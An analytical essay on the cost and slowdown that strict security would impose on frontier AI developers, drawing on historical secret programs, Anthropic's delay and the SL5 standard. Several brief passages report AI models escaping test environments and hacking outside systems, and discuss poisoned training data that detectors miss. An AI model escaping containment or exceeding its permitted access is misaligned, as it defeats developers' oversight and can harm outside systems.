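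The standard calls for holding all outside data in a separate area, scanning it automatically and sending suspicious items to human reviewers. The reviewers would be affordable. Suppose a developer collects 10 billion web pages and its detector wrongly flags one in 10,000. Reviewers would have to check a million harmless pages, which at one minute each would take about 16,700 hours, or roughly nine person-years.

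Missed detections are a bigger problem. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available methods are "insufficient against sophisticated adversaries" and that full protection needs a research breakthrough. They ask developers to record which detector checked which data, so that developers can scan the data again when detectors improve. Until then, a developer could spend enough to make its weights very difficult to steal and still not know whether its training data was clean.

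Companies have made more progress against later tampering. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) describes a prototype that checks whether a model's answers come from a particular set of weights. While building it, the company began signing all of its internal token traffic, and the signatures have exposed one rare, harmless error. Such a system could detect that an intruder had replaced a model with an altered copy. It couldn't detect poisoned training data, because the poisoned weights would be the ones the company had approved.

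Anthropic also plans to keep central records of all its critical AI development by January 2027 and have AI systems search them for signs of theft or tampering. Storage and computing would probably account for most of the expense, and researchers would have to wait for approval only if the company acted on an alert.

Estimates of how much sabotage would slow AI developers are guesses. For the end of 2026, Dean projected that US attacks would slow the leading Chinese project by 2% and that Chinese attacks would slow the leading American one by 1%. For the end of 2027, he projected 40% and 5%. By those figures, an American developer concerned only with sabotage would lose by accepting a 20% slowdown to prevent a 5% one. A Chinese developer might gain, although in Dean's scenario it suffers the 40% slowdown despite having already isolated its network and restricted its staff. Dean based the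 figures partly on a poll of about ten people, so they deserve little weight.

### What developers disclose

Anthropic said in May 2024 that about 8% of its employees worked on areas related to security, and it expected the share to grow. It does not appear to have updated the figure. Those employees would make up a much smaller share of the company's costs. Its revenue of $17.0 billion and operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026 imply costs of almost $17.6 billion, or about $70 billion a year at that rate. If a company with those costs had 5,000 employees, 8% would be 400 people. At $1 million a year each, including stock, they would account for less than 0.6% of its costs, not counting spending on security equipment and buildings.

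In February 2026 Anthropic said that its ASL-3 safeguards had come at reasonable cost. ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) is a set of protections against theft and customer misuse of models that could help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic gave no amount, and it has an obvious reason to describe its own safety program as affordable.

The statement also gives little information about the cost of stopping states. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, an essay critical of the company, quotes the policy behind ASL-3. In that policy, Anthropic promises strong protection against criminal groups, corporate spies and untargeted attacks by state-sponsored hackers, but not against sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. This goal is close to RAND's level 3.

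The essay argues that Anthropic may have missed even that goal, because corporate spies would include teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. These companies supply much of Anthropic's computing, so some of their employees may be able to reach the machines that run its models. Whether they could steal the weights depends on protections that Anthropic keeps secret. If the critics are right, ASL-3 cost less than level 3 because it provided less protection.

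Anthropic told investors in the prospectus for its share sale that it had postponed training a new base model for over a month to guard better against weight theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). The company also warned that safety measures could slow its progress compared with competitors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the law requires the company to balance shareholders' profits against the interests of others affected by its conduct. This gives its directors some room to spend more on protection than shareholders alone would want.

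On 30 November 2026 the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks, which may be the delay already mentioned. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the first stage of training the next model would begin in January instead of November. Amodei wanted time to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its makers intend. The company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on new models to safeguards.

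The announcement is rare evidence of a slowdown at an AI company. If Anthropic started a new base model every 26 weeks, a six-week delay would lengthen one interval to 32 weeks and cut the rate of progress over that period by 19%. If it started one every year, the cut would be about 10%. Security alone probably caused a smaller slowdown, because some of the time was for alignment. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) adds that the delay did not apply to the rest of the company's research.

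The total could still grow. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying he might extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he told the public no specific incident had caused the delay. A developer that had prepared its security earlier might have avoided much of the delay.

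Other developers have said more about their security measures than about what they spent on them or how much the measures slowed their work. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had moved some of its technology to offline computers and blocked outside connections unless staff got approval. The company had also put sensitive projects inside "tents", and employees had to check that a colleague belonged to the same tent before discussing a project in a shared office. The Manhattan Project compartmentalized its work in much the same way. OpenAI did not say how much this slowed its work.

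Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommends protection comparable to RAND's level 4 for a model that could fully automate AI research. For nearly the same situation, Thiergart and colleagues recommend level 5, which assumes an attacker with 100 times the budget of level 4's. Meta published the weights of its Llama models, so it had no need to protect them from theft after their release. None of the three companies appears to have published the share of its budget it spends protecting its models.

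Security officials at these companies take the highest security level seriously. OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer both contributed to the SL5 Standard, although that does not commit their employers to following it.

### Anthropic's test of extreme security

Anthropic has tried to find out how much strict security would slow its work. In February 2026 it proposed a "mock secure research environment", a very small copy of its main systems run under extreme security, with isolated networks, a few controlled remote connections called "green lines", and matching physical protection. Staff would then see how this affected their productivity. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) preserves the successive versions of the plan.

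By 2 April the company had chosen this as one of two long-range security projects, along with the system for checking which weights produced an answer. The first phase was to produce a list of the parts needed and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines by 15 May.

On 5 May Anthropic moved the deadline to 30 September because it preferred to assign the staff to a broad upgrade of its existing defenses. It also reported that early discussions had left it skeptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive. It had not yet finished the test, and it didn't explain whether the main obstacle was money, equipment or lost productivity.

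The company's next report, on 19 October, was more positive. The company had built prototype environments and run workloads in them to measure lost productivity. It had also studied the systems that would take longest to change and begun to introduce some of the necessary controls in its real operations. It planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. But it had done little on physical security, so the prototypes tested only part of the original design.

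The October report gives no figure for lost productivity, and Anthropic does not appear to have published one since. The company may have a figure internally, as it removes sensitive details from its public roadmap and shows the full version to its employees and board. Publishing a single percentage would probably help other developers more than it would help spies.

Such a percentage would measure only part of the slowdown. Running workloads in a prototype can show how much slower a program starts or how often it fails without an internet connection, but not how many researchers would refuse to work in a windowless room or what a team would miss because it couldn't talk to another team. Both problems have been among the main complaints about secret laboratories since the 1940s.

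AI developers can measure how much security slows research in a way earlier programs could not. They can give identical copies of an AI system the same research tasks, one copy in an open environment and the other in a secure one, and compare how many tasks each finishes. This test would become more informative as AI systems did more of the research, but it would still leave out vetting, hiring and the effects on people.

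### Would strict security stop research?

People who expect a large slowdown reason roughly as follows.

1. AI research advances through many experiments, and researchers usually need the result of one before they can design the next.
2. Strict security adds a delay to each experiment, because somebody has to test and sign the code, approve the use of the model or bring in outside data.
3. These delays add up, and researchers exchange fewer ideas.
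4. Safety researchers suffer as well, since they need to examine the most capable models closely.
5. A careful developer therefore falls behind less careful ones and has less influence over how the technology develops.

The SL5 Standard supports the second step well, but the size of the effect depends on how long the experiments take. If a researcher needs half a day to prepare an experiment that runs for two days, and security adds one day, the cycle grows from 2.5 to 3.5 days and the researcher completes 29% fewer experiments. For an experiment that runs for 20 days, the same delay reduces the number completed by less than 5%. The reduction would be largest for small, quick experiments, unless researchers could prepare several at once.

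Nevo replies that most staff would not need direct access to the weights. A researcher can question a model or submit a training job and get the results without being able to copy the model. The company could then apply the strictest rules to a few systems and the people who run them.

The SL5 Standard follows this idea by keeping as little software as possible inside the weight enclaves and letting people and AI systems try out unreviewed code in confined environments elsewhere on the network.

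How far this reduces the slowdown depends on how normal the work outside the enclaves can be. If 10% of a company's work needs direct access and slows by half, while the other 90% slows by 5%, the overall slowdown is

0.10 × 50% + 0.90 × 5% = 9.5%.

If the other 90% slows by 25%, the total slowdown rises to 27.5%, and most of the loss comes from people who never touch the weights. The standard makes this second case quite plausible, because everyone who uses the isolated network has to sit in a Red Zone, without a phone or an internet connection. Only people with the highest clearance may enter Red Zones unescorted, and at least two of them have to be present at all times. Nevo is right that access to weights can be narrow, but that doesn't help much if level 5 also requires the whole research staff to work in Red Zones.

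His reply also works less well for research secrets. A researcher can do without the weights but not without knowing which methods work.

The concern about safety research is partly right. Interpretability researchers study the calculations inside a model, and the standard lists their work among the tasks that must happen inside an enclave. If 80% of a team's work needs direct access and slows by 50%, and the rest slows by 5%, the team slows by 41% overall, more than four times the company-wide figure in the first example. Researchers who test a model only by asking it questions would slow down much less. A developer could also reduce the slowdown by building interpretability tools for the enclave in advance and paying for extra staff to approve the researchers' code.

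Outside evaluators would face similar problems. Amodei wants independent evaluators to work inside AI companies with "employee-like access". Under the standard, an evaluator without the highest clearance would need an escort in any Red Zone. Companies could vet a few permanent evaluators in advance, but vetting every academic with a useful idea would be impractical.

The last step of the argument assumes that falling behind is bad. Amodei has called for the whole industry to slow down so that safety work can keep pace, and he wants governments to block models whose safety and security have not kept up with their abilities. A developer that acted alone would bear the full competitive disadvantage of the delay, but if all developers had to meet the same standard, the disadvantage would be smaller and the delay might even be useful. A leading company can also lose its advantage through weak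 security, since a rival that steals its model catches up at once.

### The AI 2027 forecast

AI 2027 gives a more detailed guess about how quickly a developer could tighten its security. Dean wrote the forecast in April 2025 about an imaginary leading US company. In the table, staff with access are those authorized to see more than a tenth of the company's most useful secrets from the past month.

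| Date | Security level for weights | Staff with access to secrets | Spies or coerced staff among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 2 | 1,000 | 5 |
| December 2025 | 2 | 1,500 | 10 |
| December 2026 | 3 | 2,000 | 20 |
| April 2027 | 3 | 300 | 3 |
| August 2027 | 4 | 200 | 1 |
| December 2027 | 5 | 100 | 0 |

The company needs about twelve months to go from level 3 to level 5. It does so only after China steals its best model in early 2027 and the US government makes its protection a top priority.

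Most of the security experts Dean cites agreed that government help would be necessary. At a workshop in November 2024, 17 of 27 people thought no company would reach level 5 on its own without legal pressure or strong incentives and government assistance. Fifteen disagreed that a government with more than $100 billion to spend could bring an entire developer to level 5 in under six months, and six agreed. This result is consistent with the SL5 Task Force's goal of switching on level 5 within six months, because the Task Force wants developers to spend years preparing first. People who attend security workshops may worry more about security than most people do.

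In the forecast, the company cuts staff access by 95% in a year without slowing down, because the forecast assumes that AI systems take over the research. They make progress five times faster than people could alone by April 2027, and 25 times faster by August. If automation arrived later, the company would have to keep hundreds more people informed or lose most of its researchers' contributions. Dean's schedule is therefore not evidence that a company of human researchers could tighten its rules this quickly.

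The forecast's final number of spies also looks too low. Ten participants in a second poll estimated a 51% chance that a carefully selected group of 200 top researchers on a US government project would include at least one spy or coerced person. If the risks are independent, that implies a chance of about 0.36% for each person. A group of 2,000 would then almost certainly include at least one, and a group of 100 would have a 30% chance of including one. A smaller group reduces the risk, but it would be optimistic to assume that it contains no spies.

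The forecast's record since April 2025 is mixed. Dean expected leading US companies to stay at level 2 through 2025 and to start restricting the data leaving their computers in 2026, but Anthropic introduced early limits on outgoing data in May 2025, when it first applied ASL-3. OpenAI's tents suggest that some companies had also begun to restrict knowledge of their projects well before the sharp reduction Dean expected in early 2027. Outsiders can't check his figure of 2,000 people with access because no company publishes that number.

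Dean correctly predicted that developers would take theft more seriously during 2026. Anthropic's willingness to delay a new model fits his account, although he expected the decisive push to come only after a theft.

His date for level 5, December 2027, looks early. Anthropic's doubts in May 2026 about isolated networks covered the next one to two years, which may include that date. The Task Force aims for 2028 or 2029. Anthropic considers it plausible that AI systems could fully automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, one to two years before level 5 would be available on the Task Force's schedule. The Task Force also thinks that, on the current path, automated AI research will probably arrive before level 5.

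## What the cases share and what they imply for an AI project

Security took about a tenth of costs or less in almost every program with usable records. Nobody measured how much it slowed a whole program. The percentages have different denominators, and the programs faced different attackers.

| Case | Security share | Of what total | Main attackers | Quality of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
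| Manhattan Project | 0.4–6% | Project cost | Soviet spies | Poor, estimated from staff numbers |
| Acknowledged classified programs, 1994 | 1–3% | Operating cost | Foreign spies | Fair, but from an undescribed sample |
| Unacknowledged programs, 1994 | 3–10% | Operating cost | Foreign spies | Weak, and hard to check |
| US classification system, 2017 | 3.3% | National defense spending | Foreign spies | Poor, and ISOO later called such data unreliable |
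| US nuclear weapons sites, 2026 | 7.9% | Weapons budget | Terrorists, spies, insiders | Good, from published budgets |
| Commercial reactors | About 7% | Cost of generating power | Small armed groups | Fair, but with no published calculation |
| Two large US banks | 0.9–1.7% | Operating expenses | Criminals, some states | Fair, but covers only cybersecurity |
| Anthropic, 2024 | About 8% | Employees | Criminals, states | Poor, a single old figure |

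An AI developer should compare itself with programs that report security as a share of operating cost or something close to it. Those are the two groups from 1994, the banks and, less exactly, the weapons sites and reactors. Anthropic's 8% of employees and the 5 to 10% of IT budgets that banks report don't belong in that comparison, because both amount to 2% or less of total costs.

The 1994 ranges are the most useful because they cover secret work that foreign states wanted to steal. They don't measure how well the protection worked, and the other cases give little reason to think that spending a higher share on protection guarantees success.

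| Case | Evidence of slowdown | Known failures |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Szilard's claim of 18 months, or 29% | Spies passed on the bomb's design |
| Special access programs | Cleared staff waited months for approval | Programs repeated one another's research |
| Classified contractors | Backlog of 725,000 investigations in 2018 | Hackers took Navy missile plans in 2018 |
| Nuclear weapons sites | The 2004 Los Alamos shutdown cost 6–18.5% of a year's operating cost, including safety work | Three protesters reached a uranium store in 2012 |
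| Commercial reactors | None measured | Mock attackers won one of 23 exercises in 2012 |
| Banks | None measured | Hackers stole from Bangladesh Bank in 2016 |
| AI developers | Anthropic delayed a model by six weeks, partly for alignment | AI models escaped test environments in 2026 |

Only Bangladesh Bank clearly failed because it spent too little. Klaus Fuchs had a pass to Los Alamos, the uranium plant had broken cameras that nobody repaired, and the Navy's contractor kept sensitive plans on a network with weaker rules than classified work required. More money would have helped in those three cases only if managers had spent it on the right weakness.

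Several programs spent less on security and slowed down less by reducing what they had to guard. Los Alamos cut its stock of classified disks by three-quarters, and Sandia's redesigned reactor needed fewer guards because its offices moved outside the fence. Managers also made exceptions when security rules threatened something important, as they did in clearing Oppenheimer in 1943. An AI developer that applied the strictest rules to everyone and allowed no exceptions would probably slow down more than these programs did.

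### A developer's bill

OpenAI has lower revenue than Anthropic but higher costs. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, reports that OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Its costs were therefore $20.9 billion for the quarter, or about $84 billion a year at that rate.

The adjusted loss leaves out stock pay, which came to $2.6 billion in the quarter according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. Including it raises the yearly figure to $94 billion. Anthropic's costs were about $70 billion a year at its third-quarter rate.

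| Developer | Yearly costs | Security at 1–3% | Security at 3–10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, without stock pay | $84 billion | $0.8–2.5 billion | $2.5–8.4 billion |
| OpenAI, with stock pay | $94 billion | $0.9–2.8 billion | $2.8–9.4 billion |
| Anthropic | $70 billion | $0.7–2.1 billion | $2.1–7.0 billion |

The two companies' totals are not quite comparable. Anthropic counts sales through its cloud partners in full, while OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales. This raises Anthropic's reported revenue, and presumably its reported costs.

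A developer would spend part of this money anyway. *Understanding Security Costs* gives 0.5 to 1% for programs with no secrets, which would be $0.4 to $0.8 billion for OpenAI. Moving from ordinary protection to the 3–10% range would cost OpenAI an extra $1.7 to $8.0 billion a year.

OpenAI and Anthropic could both afford this security spending. OpenAI's adjusted loss is about $44 billion a year at the third-quarter rate, and spending $8.4 billion a year more would increase it by 19%. Anthropic raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public in November 2026, according to Ortutay. That would cover $7.0 billion a year for more than eleven years.

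Security for a government project would cost a similar amount. Berg and Ho (2025) calculate in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* that the Manhattan Project took 0.4% of US economic output at its peak, equal to about $122 billion a year today. OpenAI already spends about two-thirds of that. Security at 3 to 10% of a $122 billion annual budget would cost $3.7 billion to $12.2 billion a year.

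Security can slow a developer's work without raising its costs. Rojas reports that the more than 100 technical employees Anthropic moved to safeguards had worked on training new models and running them efficiently. Their pay stays the same, so the company's total spending hardly changes, but it gets less work done on its next model.

### Chips, racks and retrofits

AI developers spend much more on machines than the programs of 1994 probably did, so security could be a smaller share of their costs. Contractors in 1994 spent most of their security money on labor, and adding 100,000 chips to a building that already has guards requires few new guards. Berg and Ho assume that hardware makes up about 80% of the cost of AI computing. If computing accounts for three-quarters of OpenAI's $84 billion in costs, hardware accounts for 60%, or about $50 billion. Applying the 3–10% range only to the other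 $34 billion gives $1.0 billion to $3.4 billion, or 1.2% to 4% of total costs.

Hardware could also raise security's share of spending, because a developer defending against states would need special chips and shielded racks. This estimate assumes 1,000 security specialists at $1 million a year each and 1,000 armed guards at $300,000 a year each, the average cost of a guard at the nuclear weapons sites. Together they would cost $1.3 billion a year. The rest of the security cost depends on how much protection adds to the price of $50 billion of hardware.

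| Extra cost of protected hardware | Total security bill | Share of $84 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1.8 billion | 2.1% |
| 3% | $2.8 billion | 3.3% |
| 10% | $6.3 billion | 7.5% |

All of these totals fall within the 1994 ranges, but nobody has published a price for the special hardware. At 10%, hardware would be four-fifths of the security cost, and the old rule that security is mostly labor would no longer hold.

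Adding protection to a finished data center would cost more than building it in from the start. Chips lose value quickly, and Berg and Ho spread the cost of chips over four years. At that rate, a developer that closed a data center with $10 billion of chips for two months to install shielding would lose about $420 million in chip value, on top of the construction cost. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's commitments to pay for computing at roughly $800 billion. If protection built in from the start added 2% to that, it would cost $16 billion over the life of the contracts. Cloud companies own much of this hardware, so Anthropic would probably pay for the protection through higher rent and not record it as security spending.

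Rapid growth makes it hard to keep security spending at a steady percentage of costs. OpenAI's costs rose from $16.8 billion in the second quarter to $20.9 billion in the third. A security budget equal to 3% of costs in the second quarter would have fallen to 2.4% in the third if nobody had increased it.

### How much slowdown a leader can afford

Money is therefore unlikely to stop a leading developer from protecting itself. Lost time could, because a rival might overtake it.

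Suppose the leader has *T* months of work left before some goal, such as an AI system that can do all of its research. Its closest rival is *L* months behind and would finish after *T* + *L* months. If security slows the leader's work by a fraction *d*, the leader needs *T* / (1 − *d*) months. It stays ahead if

*T* / (1 − *d*) < *T* + *L*,

which rearranges to

*d* < *L* / (*T* + *L*).

| Work left | 3-month lead | 6-month lead | 12-month lead |
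|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| 12 months | 20% | 33% | 50% |
| 24 months | 11% | 20% | 33% |

Ortutay reports Amodei's view that the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another and that their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six to twelve months. With two years of work left, a company could therefore slow down by about 11% without falling behind an American rival that trails it by three months, or by 20 to 33% if it worried only about China. The lower figures are safer, since Amodei described six to twelve months as the most one should expect.

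A single delay shortens a lead in the same way. Anthropic's six-week (1.4-month) postponement would take nearly half of a three-month lead and almost a quarter of a six-month one. Spread over 24 months of work, it equals a permanent slowdown of about 5%.

The table also shows why preparing early and tightening the rules late is attractive. A 20% slowdown adds six months if it applies to all 24 months of work, but only a month and a half if it applies just to the last six months. The disadvantage is that spies can steal research before the rules are tightened.

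The condition assumes that the race has an end. If the race continues indefinitely, a rival that works faster will eventually catch up, whatever the leader's head start. The condition also assumes that the rival keeps a constant pace and steals nothing, and the assumption about theft is the weaker one. If a rival has a 50% chance of stealing the leader's best model and catching up at once, a six-month lead shrinks to three months on average. Perfect protection would then preserve more of the lead if it delayed the leader by less than three months, which for *T* = 24 means a slowdown below 11%. If theft were certain, any slowdown under 20% would leave the leader better off than no protection.

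### Adding sabotage

Sabotage directly delays the leading project. Hardening a project (making it more difficult to steal from, sabotage or shut down) also takes time. If the project has *T* months of work left and hardening reduces its speed by a fraction *d*, the work takes *T* × *d* / (1 − *d*) months longer. Hardening saves time overall if this added time is less than the expected delay it prevents.

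Take a developer with 24 months of work left. Without hardening, it has a 50% chance of suffering one attack that costs eight months, for example because it has to discard a corrupted model and train a new one. Hardening lowers that chance to 10%. The expected delay it prevents is

(0.50 − 0.10) × 8 = 3.2 months.

If hardening slows the work by 10%, it adds 24 × 0.10 / 0.90 = 2.7 months, and the developer finishes half a month sooner on average than without hardening. At 20% it adds six months, and the developer finishes almost three months later. The break-even point is a slowdown of just under 12%.

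A developer that mainly fears losing the race should accept more slowdown from hardening than one that wants to finish as early as possible. Suppose the same developer has a six-month lead. Without hardening, it has a 50% chance of an eight-month setback, which would put it behind. Hardening that slows its work by 15% would add 4.2 months and prevent an expected loss of 3.2 months, so the developer would finish later on average. But it would still have a lead of 1.8 months and a 90% chance of keeping it.

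All of the attack figures in this example are assumptions. The example also treats the rival as safe from sabotage and leaves out how the security rules would slow recovery work. Counting the slower recovery reduces the benefit of hardening from 3.2 months to 3.1 in the 10% case. The historical cases can't supply better attack figures, because the Manhattan Project's agents confirmed no cases of enemy sabotage, and mock attacks on reactors show how often a defense fails but not how often anyone would attack it.

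The calculation leaves out sabotage that nobody notices. A poisoned model that appears to work causes no delay, so it counts as no loss in the formula, although it might do far more harm than a failed training run.

### What economic models recommend

Economists usually ask how much protection is worth buying, given the money at risk. In Gordon and Loeb's model, which suits banks, a firm should never spend more than about 37% of its expected loss on protection.

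By that rule, a developer could justify spending $2.5 billion a year only if it expected to lose at least $6.8 billion a year without the protection, such as from a 10% yearly chance of losing $68 billion. At the same 10% chance, spending $8.4 billion a year would require a potential loss of about $228 billion. A stolen frontier model might be worth that much to a foreign state, but the developer would still have its own copy and most of its customers. Its private loss could easily be smaller, so the most it could justify spending under the rule could be well below what the public would want.

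The ceiling also depends on protection improving gradually, with each dollar achieving less than the one before. Defense against a capable state may work differently, because the attacker needs only one open route. Suppose $6 billion would close every route and prevent an expected loss of $10 billion, while any smaller amount would achieve nothing. Spending the $6 billion would be worthwhile, but the ceiling would limit the developer to $3.7 billion.

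Gordon and Loeb's model treats a firm's exposure as fixed. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, lets it depend on how the firm uses AI. The firm chooses *α*, how widely it deploys AI, and *z*, how much it invests in security. (Choi writes *d* for the second, which here already means slowdown.) The AI has capability *θ*, and *λ* measures how much damage a breach does, given the firm's internal controls. The expected loss is

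*α* / (*α* + *z*) × *λαθ*.

The first part is the chance of a breach, which rises with deployment and falls with security investment. The second is the damage, which grows with capability because Choi assumes firms give more capable AI access to more data and more authority to act. When *λθ* is above 1, the best investment is *z* = *α*(√(*λθ*) − 1), which leaves a breach probability of 1/√(*λθ*).

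| Damage times capability (*λθ*) | Best security investment per unit of AI deployed | Breach probability the firm accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 9 | 2 | 33% |
| 100 | 9 | 10% |

These quantities are indexes, not dollar amounts, so a project can't use them to set a budget. They do suggest that security spending should rise as models improve, and that a percentage from 1994 may be too low for a product that keeps getting more capable.

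Choi's main result is that better AI can lead a firm to use less of it. Suppose *λ* = 2 and the firm's organizational readiness, which makes AI more productive without adding risk, is also 2. Raising capability from 0.5 to 2 then lowers the best level of deployment from 1.5 to 1, because the added risk outweighs the added productivity. Above a capability of 2, the productivity gain outweighs the risk, and the best level of deployment rises again, reaching 3 at a capability of 8. A firm can avoid the fall by limiting what each AI system can reach, which reduces *λ*. The same reasoning supports weight enclaves, which confine the damage to a few systems.

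The model is better suited to companies that use AI than to companies that build it. It includes only the risk that deployment adds, so it predicts no loss for a firm that deploys nothing. But a developer that keeps its best AI system to itself still has weights that a spy can steal.

Both models handle irreversible losses poorly because they minimize an average. A bank that accepts a 10% chance of a breach each year can repair the damage, but a developer that accepted the same chance for five years would have a 41% chance of losing its weights at least once, and it could never get them back. Choi notes that a firm that dislikes uncertainty would put the cost higher than the model's estimate, but that adjustment still assumes the firm can value the loss in money and compare it with profit. Neither model includes harm to outsiders in the firm's decision, although Choi shows that counting it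 would make it desirable to deploy less.

Choi also excludes cases in which breaches do so much damage that deploying no AI is the best choice at some levels of capability. For a developer, the equivalent would be to postpone training until its defenses were ready. Anthropic's six-week delay is a small example, and neither model would have produced an estimate of its length.

### Researchers, human and automated

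The older programs depended on people, and security slowed them mostly by making people wait and keeping them from talking to one another. AI systems now do a growing part of the research at AI companies. Ortutay reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR attributed much of the increase to help from AI.

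Automated researchers need no background investigation and aren't bothered by isolation, so vetting and isolation could slow an AI project less than the historical cases would predict. But if every copy of an AI researcher runs on the same weights, an attacker who corrupts those weights gains thousands of insiders at once. The AI may also cause trouble without an attacker, so a developer has to guard against its own models as well as against people who might help an enemy, as wartime programs did. During the summer of 2026, according to Johnson, models from several companies escaped their test environments and in some cases hacked into outside systems.

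A fixed delay slows progress by a larger percentage when research is faster. Anthropic plans to try waiting two weeks before it uses a new frontier model to help train later ones. If each generation of models depended on the one before and took 26 weeks, the wait would slow progress by 2/28, or 7%. If AI cut the cycle to eight weeks, the same wait would slow it by 20%. Doubling everyone's speed would halve both *T* and *L*, so the percentage slowdown a project could tolerate would stay the same, but a month spent waiting for a clearance would use up twice as large a share of the lead.

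Many researchers at American AI companies were born abroad, including in China, which raises a security problem the older programs also faced. The Manhattan Project relied on European refugees, and one of its most damaging spies was the German-born Fuchs. Another was David Greenglass, who was born in New York. A rule against foreigners would not have kept him out, and it would have excluded Szilard and many others.

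*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report that calls for much stronger security, claims that China's Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every frontier laboratory in the United States. Outsiders can't check this, because a successful spy leaves no public trace. If the claim is true, Chinese developers may be closer behind than their published models suggest, and measures to keep new intruders out will not remove people who already have access.

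Excluding everyone born in a rival country would greatly slow an AI project. If a rule removed 30% of a company's researchers and output fell in proportion, the slowdown would exceed the 20% that a developer with a six-month lead and two years of work left could absorb without falling behind. Other scientists might also leave or decline to join, as Asian American scientists did at the weapons laboratories after the Wen Ho Lee case. Monitoring everyone's access to the most sensitive systems would probably slow the work less and would also catch native-born spies.

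### Customers and shareholders

Unlike the Manhattan Project, AI developers sell the public access to their models over the internet, so they have to keep copies of the weights on machines that process users' requests. Banks are the closest historical parallel, since they also serve the public online under constant attack, but they can reverse many of their losses.

A developer could isolate its unreleased models and apply less strict protection to the ones it sells. It would depend on the older models for income while it tested the new ones. Johnson quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had paused the general release of new models until it improved its tools for detecting misuse, and had limited its own employees' use of another model. Neither restriction was mainly about theft, but isolating a model for security would also reduce sales. If a six-week delay reduced Anthropic's revenue by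 5% during those weeks, the company would lose about $390 million that would not appear in its security budget.

Government programs never had to earn their money, and some were allowed to hide their spending, but a private developer has to persuade investors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz concluded, less generously, from the company's share filing that the company played down its willingness to make sacrifices for safety and would not slow down unless the industry did. The six-week delay a month later is modest evidence against the strongest version of that view.

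Investors showed no clear sign of objecting to the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to $106.45 on the day Amodei announced it, though other news may have caused the rise. EconoTimes reports that the company first sold the shares at $83. Outside shareholders would have struggled to stop the delay anyway, because a trust with no financial stake elects most of Anthropic's directors and the founders' company holds 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Few rivals have this structure, so they may be less free to spend on security.

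A private developer is also limited in what it can do about states. It can't expel a diplomat, search intelligence files or threaten to retaliate. American law doesn't require even nuclear reactor owners to defend against foreign militaries, and banks asked the National Security Agency for help when Iranian hackers flooded their websites with traffic. If a developer tried to stop a state by itself, security could take up more than 10% of its costs and still leave gaps that only a government could close.

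A government could also impose the same security rules on every developer. If security slows both the leader and its rival by the same fraction, *d*, they finish after *T* / (1 − *d*) and (*T* + *L*) / (1 − *d*) months, so the gap between them grows from *L* to *L* / (1 − *d*). A 20% slowdown would stretch a six-month lead to seven and a half months. An American rule would widen the gap only between American companies. Against a Chinese developer that ignored it, the leader would still lose its lead if security slowed it by more than *L* / (*T* + *L*).
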